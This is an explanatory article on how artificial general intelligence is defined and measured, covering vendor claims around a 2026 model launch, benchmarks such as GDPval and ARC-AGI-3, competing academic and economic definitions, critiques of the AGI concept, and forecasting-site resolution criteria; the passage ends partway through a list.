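# Open and community-defined measures of artificial general intelligence

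## How companies came to define and announce AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI with the breadth of human ability. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition or on a test, so the companies that develop and sell AI models (vendors) publish their own definitions, write some of the tests, report many of the scores and choose when to announce a breakthrough. Foundations, university groups and large groups of volunteers who write questions have tried to build measures that outsiders can inspect, run or govern. Those measures also have weaknesses, and vendors can influence them.

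### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* (Asianet Newsable), citing The Verge, gives a longer version of his remarks. He predicted that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", perhaps to this model, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

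Brockman had been vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now", and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That second claim depends on what other people count as AGI, but he mentioned no survey of them. Earlier in the interview, he had praised Alan Turing for sidestepping the undefined word "intelligent" with an operational test of whether a person can tell a machine from a human in conversation. He proposed no equivalent for AGI, which he called "almost this blurry thing". He came closest when he described a system that behaves as one would expect of a real AI, in that it can learn from its users and adapt to them.

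OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had given it legal consequences) and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes that exchange from The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI loses nothing by using.

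Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was blunter, saying within days of the launch that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that he had a financial interest in the claim and had already made it once that year. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had earlier told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an AI agent would qualify as AGI if it created an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app was popular only briefly. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

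The AGI Society, an association with its own conference and journal, examined both September statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) and found no definition, test or threshold in either. The Society attributes "I do think we're there" to the Stratechery interview, but the line is not in that transcript; Brockman said it at the briefing. Anyone checking the claims therefore needs a standard from elsewhere, and the obvious place to look is OpenAI's own earlier writing.

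### OpenAI's definitions, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI, from its April 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard reads it as two conditions, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do that work without a person directing every action. The definition is less measurable than it sounds, because OpenAI left open whether "most" refers to occupations, tasks or wages, which humans the system must beat, whether physical work counts, and whether matching human quality at a lower price counts as outperforming. The wording also changes as people repeat it. In its report on the Astra launch, Fortune (2026) gave the old definition as doing *all* economically valuable work as well as humans or better, which is stricter about breadth and looser about quality.

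In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used another formula in a blog post on the company's plans: AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Work and autonomy had both dropped out. Then in July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of five levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
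3. Agents, which can act on a user's behalf for days.
4. Innovators, which help to invent things.
5. Organisations, which do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI executives placed the company on level 1 and close to level 2. A scale with several levels is better suited than a single threshold to a technology that improves unevenly. But OpenAI published no test for any of the levels, so only OpenAI could announce that it had reached one.

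Its leaders then became less enthusiastic about the term. Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term, and days before the Astra launch he reportedly called it "an irrelevant marketing term" at best. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* sets that remark beside Brockman's. Brockman had said earlier in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there". R&D World reports that his target was an AI that could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, with uneven performance above that floor. This definition is narrower than the charter's because it leaves out everything that happens away from a screen, and the percentage is not based on a defined scale.

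The Indian Express's *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* made the same complaint in April 2026, that the exact meaning of AGI had blurred since 2018. The article followed a new set of principles from Altman, including one that democratic processes, and not AI labs alone, should settle key decisions about AI. Whether a model counts as AGI seems a fair candidate for such a decision. In September, Brockman gave his own answer at a press briefing.

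Brockman told reporters, according to Fortune, that he had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, but that it had instead come in bits and pieces. If so, refusing to name a date or a score is honest. That explanation fits less well with a slogan that announces an era, and the slogan has commercial value. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian Computer Society that the term is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

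### GDPval, a benchmark from a vendor

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is the closest the company has come to measuring its charter's definition of AGI. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. A typical item gives the model the files a professional would work from and asks for a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo.

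OpenAI started from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. It then picked 44 occupations in those sectors that are done largely at a computer and account for a large share of wages, including software developers, lawyers, registered nurses and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 30 items per occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. OpenAI published five per occupation (220 in all) and kept the rest private.

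An expert from the same occupation compares two pieces of work, one from the model and one from a human professional, without knowing which is which, and judges whether one is better or they are equally good. The professional's work is the human baseline, meaning the performance of a described group of people on the same tasks. The description matters because a lawyer with 14 years of practice is harder to match than a new graduate, and a vendor could truthfully report "human level" against either.

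OpenAI's headline figure adds wins and ties together. A model that won 20 of 100 comparisons, tied 30 and lost 50 would score 50%, which sounds like parity even though the model lost more than twice as often as it won. The charter used the word "outperform", and a tie does not meet that standard.

There is a larger gap between GDPval's items and actual jobs. The items are fully specified and the model gets one attempt, while nurses and engineers spend much of their day finding out what the task is, asking colleagues, and changing the plan when something turns out to be wrong. OpenAI acknowledged this when it released GDPval. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people claim it measures. A high GDPval score is decent evidence that a model produces good documents from clear instructions, but weaker evidence that it could hold the job,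 which is closer to what the charter definition describes.

GDPval is careful work and shows no obvious bias towards OpenAI's own models. In the first results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which won or tied just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI featured GDPval prominently when it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, after that model had won or tied about 71% of them.

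Nine months later, at the launch that supposedly opened the AGI era, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported forty rows of results, none of them for GDPval. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason, such as the benchmark having become too easy or a preference for newer tests of the same kind of work. It did include several results on which Astra trailed a competitor, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions (57.2% against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1). But the tests that replaced GDPval do not address the charter definition. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multistep office workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional tasks. The tables have no column for human scores, so a reader cannot tell whether Astra outperforms humans at most work, some of it or very little.

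### What can come between a score and an ability

The Astra tables are also a convenient place to see three other problems that every measure of AGI has to deal with.

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. All six models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, a spread of about seven questions. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to separate them. A saturated benchmark still shows that a model can answer its questions, but not how far the model's ability extends beyond them.

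Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the flaws were old enough to have appeared in training data, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memorization may explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and the published figures do not separate the two effects. Astra still scored higher than Sol, which suggests that the original benchmark ranked them correctly even if it overstated their abilities.

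The last of the three is the harness, the software that controls a model's tools, memory and inputs during a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI published the higher figure, with a footnote about the settings.

A vendor makes many such choices before publishing a score. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI ran Anthropic's models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. Eight of the forty rows are labeled "internal", so outsiders cannot repeat them and have to trust OpenAI's report. OpenAI disclosed these facts, and nothing in them suggests cheating.

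### Independent, open and community-governed

People who object to this arrangement tend to use "independent" and "open" interchangeably when they ask for other benchmarks. A measure is independent of vendors when the body that designs and runs it does not sell the models under test. It is open to inspection when outsiders can read enough of the definition, items and scoring rule to check a result. It is governed by a community when its rules can change only through a procedure that outsiders can see, take part in and contest.

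ARC-AGI-3 has the first of these properties but little of the others. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, is a non-profit, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and sells no models. It withholds the puzzles it uses for official scores, which is a sensible precaution against contamination but also stops outsiders from inspecting them. The foundation also sets the rules and decides which harness is standard. GDPval is nearly the reverse case. Anyone can read 220 of its items, but its owner, OpenAI, sells models. Many working professionals wrote those items, but none of them has a vote on how OpenAI scores or reports the results.

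Vendors also choose how to use results from independent evaluators. In OpenAI's announcement, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, praises Astra as the best model his organisation had ever tested. OpenAI did not include the foundation's warning that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI, because the benchmark's closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

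A measure of AGI can be independent in some parts and dependent in others, so it helps to consider each part separately. Somebody has to choose a definition of AGI, and people who disagree about it need a way to settle on one. Somebody has to write the questions and keep them secret while letting others check the result. The test also needs a harness, a way to report results, and a rule for combining them into one score. All of this needs an owner and money. The result also has to affect contracts, law or public debate, or a vendor can ignore it.

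## Competing definitions of AGI and what each would measure

Testing for AGI requires deciding which tasks count, which people to compare the machine with, and how well it has to do. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify most of this. Several researchers have been more specific, but their definitions differ so much that a model can look close to AGI under one and far from it under another.

### Profiles of human ability

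The most detailed definition came in October 2025 from a group of 33 people, mostly at universities and non-profits. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To test for this, the group used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The psychologists used factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who can repeat a string of digits backwards can usually also keep track of a changing list, the two tests probably draw on a common ability, in this case working memory.

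The group took ten domains from the theory. Three of them concern memory: working memory, the storage of long-term memories and their retrieval. Two concern the processing of sights and sounds. The other five are speed, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, general knowledge, and reading and writing. Each domain is worth a tenth of an "AGI score", and only 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

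Many of the questions are easy for people, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks rather than publish a fixed set of questions to run automatically, and anyone can check a model by hand with the best material available at the time. A vendor therefore has no complete list of questions to train on, but two careful testers could give the same model different scores.

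A pass mark of 100% probably excludes most of the well-educated people named in the definition. The group says it wants abilities that such people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all of them. But its sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Most well-educated adults would know one or two of these, but few would know everything on a list of that kind.

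A map of human abilities also may not fit a machine. Repeating digits is good evidence of a person's working memory because psychologists found that this skill correlates with others. The same correlations may not hold in a language model, and a developer can train a model on digit tasks without improving anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. One of them, Kevin McGrew, helped develop it, though they also refer readers to the theory's critics.

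Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published a similar scheme in March 2026. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, list ten abilities that they expect to matter for general intelligence:

- perception
- generation of text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and inhibition
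- problem solving
- social cognition

Under their protocol, testers give AI systems a broad set of tasks for each ability, using items they have kept private. They then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults and find where each system falls in the range of human results. Burnell and Kelly thought existing tests were weakest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and Google offered prizes for better ones.

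The two lists overlap, but general knowledge makes up a tenth of the score for Hendrycks and colleagues and has no entry of its own on DeepMind's list. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* that before encyclopedias and the internet, people treated knowing many facts as a hallmark of intelligence. They now put more value on reasoning about new problems. Language models hold many facts, so a list chosen to flatter Google's own products would probably have given general knowledge a separate entry.

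The human baseline probably matters more than the list. A representative sample of adults includes many people who never learned calculus. A model that did well at algebra but failed at calculus could outscore most of the sample and still lose marks under the other definition, which explicitly covers calculus. DeepMind's protocol also has no pass mark. It could place a model above 90% of adults in reasoning but below 80% of adults in learning, and the reader would still have to decide whether that was AGI.

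### DeepMind's levels

DeepMind researchers had offered pass marks earlier, in a 2023 paper called *Levels of AGI*. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues rated a system's performance separately from its generality. A chess program can be superhuman at chess and useless at everything else, while a chatbot can be mediocre at a great many things. Their scale of performance has six levels:

- Level 0, no AI.
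- Level 1, emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Level 2, competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Level 3, expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 4, virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, superhuman: better than everyone.

An AI must perform at a given level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, to get that level's label as a general system. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and Google's own chatbot, Bard, at level 1, which they called "Emerging AGI".

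For a task such as writing in English, "skilled" adults here are only those who are fluent and literate in English. The median member of that group is harder to beat than the median adult in DeepMind's 2026 framework, so "better than half of people" means different things in the two DeepMind papers.

The levels also come without a test. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, credit Morris and colleagues with separating narrow superhuman systems from general ones, but object that they don't specify which tasks should count or how to sample them. Two teams could therefore follow Morris and colleagues' paper and rate the same model differently, if one picked tasks on which the model is an expert and the other picked tasks on which it is barely emerging.

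### Learning instead of knowing

Other researchers care less about what a system can already do than about how it copes with something new. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and was one of the authors of the levels, worked out a mathematical version of this idea with Marcus Hutter in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

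Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be a game, a maze or anything else a computer can simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so a simple environment carries more weight than a complicated one. The sum runs over all such environments.

The formula has no human baseline, so a machine does not score higher for resembling humans. Nobody can calculate it, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program, so testers have to approximate it. The AGI Society lists one attempt, an "anytime" test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that can evaluate both slow and fast agents in automatically generated environments.

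François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, took a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected that a developer can buy skill at any known task with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. A high score may then tell us about the developer's budget and not about the system. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

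generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over a range of tasks. Priors are what the system knows before it starts. Experience is the practice it gets, and generalization difficulty is how far the final test departs from that practice. If one player needs ten games to reach a certain standard and another needs a million, they end up with the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

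The formula has no threshold at which a system becomes AGI. In 2024, Chollet suggested an informal one: AGI will be here when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. Testing this requires a continuing search for such tasks, so no single finished benchmark can show that a system has crossed the threshold.

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles grew out of Chollet's idea. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the benchmark tests: exploring, modeling how the environment works, working out the goal, and planning a route to it. The score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it takes compared with people. This covers only part of Chollet's formula, because "experience" also includes practice during training. ARC Prize can count every move inside a puzzle, but it cannot see how many similar puzzles a vendor may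 have used in training.

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, reviewed many such definitions in 2025 and settled on AGI as an "artificial scientist". Like Chollet, he sees intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. His ideal system acts on its own, learns cause and effect by experiment, and judges when to keep exploring and when to use what it has already found. Bennett did not specify a test or a pass mark. A fair test would presumably give a system an unexplained phenomenon and a limited supply of data and energy, then check whether its explanation held up. This would be slow and expensive, and judges would need expertise in whatever the system had studied. But it would be hard to pass by memorizing answers, since nobody would know them yet.

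### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, avoided theory altogether. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published ten tasks and bet on whether AI would manage eight of them by that date. They described four tasks as what one might expect of ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability and four as near the limit of the best humans. In their order, the tasks are:

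1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and discuss its plot and characters.
2. Do much the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by working with a non-expert.
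7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human help. If AI manages eight tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel acceptable to both will decide. The suggested limit for each task is about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten separate systems do not count.

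A system that could do everything on the list expected of ordinary adults and experts would score six points. To reach the pass mark of eight, it would also have to do two of the four tasks that almost no human can do. Marcus and Brundage said only that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality. They did not say that fewer than eight would prove its absence, which would be a strange standard because nearly everyone would fail it.

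Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, confuses this list with the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, presenting the ten tasks as a way to make that definition's "well-educated adult" standard tangible. Marcus and Brundage wrote the tasks ten months before the definition appeared, and very few well-educated adults could complete one of them, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

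### Economic tests

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by work, and some people in the industry have tried to make that approach more exact. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes an "Economic Turing Test" for it. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes the test for a given job if it does the work and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Transformative AI arrives when agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. This replaces the charter's "most" with a number, but employers would have to cooperate in an experiment that deceives them.

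Huang used a much narrower standard, a billion-dollar company. According to Fortune (2026), Lex Fridman had suggested this standard to him, and few AI researchers would accept it because success in business might not require the whole range of human cognitive skills.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks for signs of AGI in the bond market. He told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of economic growth raises real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) by roughly one point. If investors believed the AI executives who talk of 10% growth, real rates would be close to 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, which Halperin partly attributes to spending on data centers, and Astra hardly moved them. Vendors cannot train a model to do well on this measure, and it has no test questions that could leak. But it measures what investors expect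 AI to do to the economy, and investors can be wrong or slow to notice.

### Whether it matters who wrote the definition

Fletcher and Khan call vendors' definitions political instruments, because the wording draws attention to some abilities and helps to justify the company's business model. They find that academic definitions put more weight on adaptation, learning and action under constraints, and less on profitable products or single impressive demonstrations. The economic definitions fit their description of vendors' definitions well, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell systems that do paid work and people at both companies define AGI in terms of that work.

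DeepMind's proposals fit this pattern less well. Its 2026 framework is structured much like the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, and it draws attention to abilities, such as learning, on which current models may do poorly. Chollet was a Google employee when he wrote the sharpest criticism of the scores that vendors like to publish. It would be hard to tell from the lists of abilities alone which lists came from companies.

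Large AI vendors have tended to set lower or less definite pass marks than outsiders, or none. Nobody outside OpenAI can say when a model has met the definition in the company's charter, and DeepMind's 2026 framework has no pass mark. DeepMind's 2023 levels do have thresholds, but under the lowest one Google could apply a label containing the word "AGI" to a chatbot it already offered. Outsiders set the two demanding pass marks, 100% of the ten domains and eight of the ten tasks. Bennett is an exception, because he has no stake in a large vendor and set no pass mark. Outsiders have interests too. Marcus, for example, has argued for years that language models fall short of general intelligence, and would have to retract a good deal if one passed.

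Vendors and outsiders also both leave physical abilities out of their measures of AGI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, notes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or motors. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that their bet would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. Although these reasons are respectable and no vendor had to request the omission, it makes AGI easier to reach for companies that sell software.

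### GPT-6 Astra against the tests

A week after the Astra launch, the AGI Society assessed the model against tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It started from the position that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and collected whatever evidence existed for each test.

For the oldest definitions, the Society relied on results from earlier GPT models. Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can pass as human in conversation, and the Lovelace Test requires it to produce something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. It would be surprising if Astra were worse at conversation than the earlier models, but that is an inference, not a test result.

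Some older proposals can only be met by a machine with a body. To pass the Coffee Test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, it must pass any test that people can construct from the ordinary objects in the room. Astra is software and could attempt the coffee only through a robot. This can count as a failure if general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar physical surroundings, which the purely cognitive definitions don't require.

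Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which measures machines by the share of human jobs they can do, is similar to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The closest evidence in this report is Astra's results on Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench, but without human scores on the same tasks, these results cannot show whether Astra passes the test.

Astra did best on ARC-AGI-3, which is based on Chollet's definition and measures efficiency in unfamiliar puzzles. With the harness adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, and Live Science reports that it took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average.

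The ARC Prize Foundation's warning that such a score is not proof of AGI sounded like a retreat because Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, published when the best models scored below 1%, had attributed the headline's promise to the foundation. Chollet was more careful at the time, saying that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, and Astra's result is consistent with that. A published pass mark, or a clear statement that there wasn't one, would have prevented the argument.

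Astra fails Chollet's informal threshold if people can still find easy things that it cannot do. The AI researcher Toby Walsh expects they will, and told ACS that he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He gave no example, so this is an expectation, not a result. Halperin gave an example from an older model, GPT-5.6, which moved his iTunes playlists to Spotify after he had spent three hours "babysitting" it.

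The best evidence for an artificial scientist comes from a system other than Astra. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra translated it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society noted that the proof still needed independent scrutiny and that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra, a distinction that the phrase "AGI era" obscures.

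Astra's part in that work bears on the tenth Marcus-Brundage task, converting proofs. But a clarification to the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so one proof is not enough. Marcus thought that Astra met one or two of the ten criteria, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), but he is one side in the bet, and the panel has until the end of 2027. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) cautions that the list is a proposal, not a universally accepted standard.

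Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes a stronger objection. Marcus and 32 others wrote the "well-educated adult" definition, but when Huang said AGI had arrived, Marcus answered with the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The objection is fair because Marcus described the list as a definition of AGI, which treats a sufficient condition as a necessary one. Huang's claim would not necessarily hold under the "well-educated adult" definition either. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and any model that still scores zero there cannot get above 90% overall.

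| Definition | Pass mark | Evidence on Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% over ten domains | The paper scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Burnell and Kelly | None; a position in the human range for each ability | OpenAI's launch tables have no human scores |
| *Levels of AGI* | Level 2 needs the median skilled adult's performance on most tasks | Depends on which tasks a tester chooses |
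| Chollet | None in the formula | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which covers part of the idea |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks as strong evidence | One or two, by Marcus's estimate |
| Bennett | None | OpenAI credits its proposed proof to another model |

People can agree on every published score and still disagree about AGI because they define general intelligence differently. Someone who defines it as learning new games efficiently has good reason to be impressed by Astra, but someone who defines it as having no large gaps compared with an educated adult has little evidence either way, because the relevant test results are missing.

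### The case against defining AGI at all

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for such a test at all. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made the classic argument for this view in their 2021 paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms with peculiar categories until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

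Raji and colleagues wrote about ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, and GLUE, a group of language tasks, because researchers treated progress on them as progress towards general ability. But their creators often chose the pictures and tasks because the data was easy to get, and had no theory to show that these represented vision or language as a whole. A score therefore supports claims about those tasks and little else. Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem, because there is no complete list of "everything" from which to draw a fair sample. Raji and colleagues wanted benchmarks for specific purposes, with clear limits on what a result means.

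Hendrycks and colleagues based their choice of ten domains on CHC theory, while ImageNet and GLUE had no such theoretical basis for what they covered. But CHC theory comes from studies of people, so it justifies the choice less well for machines, whose abilities may not be correlated in the same way.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related point but keep the term AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they respond to an essay in *Nature* that claimed AGI had already arrived. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that some people later redefined it as success on benchmarks while commercial incentives grew. They want to restore the older meaning. Raji and colleagues would presumably ask how anyone could test for that meaning without building another limited benchmark that claims to measure general ability.

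In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal, however well someone might measure it. They argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, makes a choice about values look like a technical matter, and lets researchers put off hard decisions about what a system is for by promising that it will be general. They add that the goal tends to exclude people who have a stake in the outcome but no place in the field. They recommend setting more specific and more varied goals, and involving more people in choosing them.

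People who see a score of 57% may assume they agree about what the other 43% consists of. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a community to define AGI, because an open process could make the number look more legitimate without making the goal any clearer. Fletcher and Khan find a precedent in intelligence testing, where power, labor markets and policy influenced what psychologists tested and what institutions did with the results.

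The best reply is that companies will claim AGI whether or not researchers define it. Brockman and Huang did not wait for a definition, and Marcus called Huang's statement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". If everyone else refuses to define AGI, the vendor's statement stands by default. A definition can also be used to check such claims without becoming a research goal, just as a legal definition of fraud does not encourage fraud.

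That reply is more convincing against Blili-Hamelin and colleagues than against Raji and colleagues, since a check with poor construct validity can mislead people too. A vendor could train a model on all ten CHC domains, reach 100% and advertise the result as independent proof of AGI. The danger is smaller if people use the tests mainly to refute claims. One large, repeatable gap is enough to disprove a company's claim that its model matches educated adults in every domain, while a perfect score shows only that testers found no gap in what they tested.

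Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that definitions of AGI seem to be multiplying now because the term becomes more ambiguous as the target gets nearer. An earlier LessWrong post, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near*, compares this to a trip to New York. The travelers agree on the direction from far away, but close up they discover that some meant the state and others the city, Brooklyn, or a particular seat in a Broadway theater. Suppose that AI will satisfy the easiest definition of AGI five years before the hardest. From 40 years away the difference hardly matters, but during those five years informed people will disagree about whether AGI exists.

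On this view, the quarrel over Astra is weak evidence that AI has come close to what people usually mean by AGI, but it is not evidence about any particular definition. A commenter on the post gave the example of someone who defines AGI as involving AIs that build Dyson spheres, structures that surround a star to capture its energy. Other people's arguments about whether AGI has arrived give that person no reason to expect a Dyson sphere soon.

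People's interests may also blur the meaning of AGI. A reader of an essay by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepted that the term gets fuzzier as AGI gets closer but also saw "motivated bad definitions" from people who find it useful to say that AGI is already here. Both explanations can be true, and a definition fixed on a known date helps with both. Marcus and Brundage fixed their tasks in 2024, and Hendrycks and colleagues fixed their domains in 2025, so neither group could adjust its standard to suit Astra. But people can still choose between standards after seeing a model, as Marcus did when he answered Huang.

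## Ways for a group to agree on a definition

A group that writes down its standard in advance, and says who will rule on disputes, makes it harder for its members to switch standards as Marcus did. Forecasting sites have tried this with written conditions, and a research institute has tried it with a vote of experts. The closest completed precedent for open drafting is the definition of "open source AI", another contested term.

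### Written conditions on forecasting sites

Metaculus is a website where volunteers predict future events and earn points for accuracy. It can award points only if people know beforehand what counts as the event, so each question has resolution criteria, the conditions for closing it and declaring an answer.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the older of the site's two main AGI questions. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, did not yet have "weakly" in its title. It required a single system to do four things:

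1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
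4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

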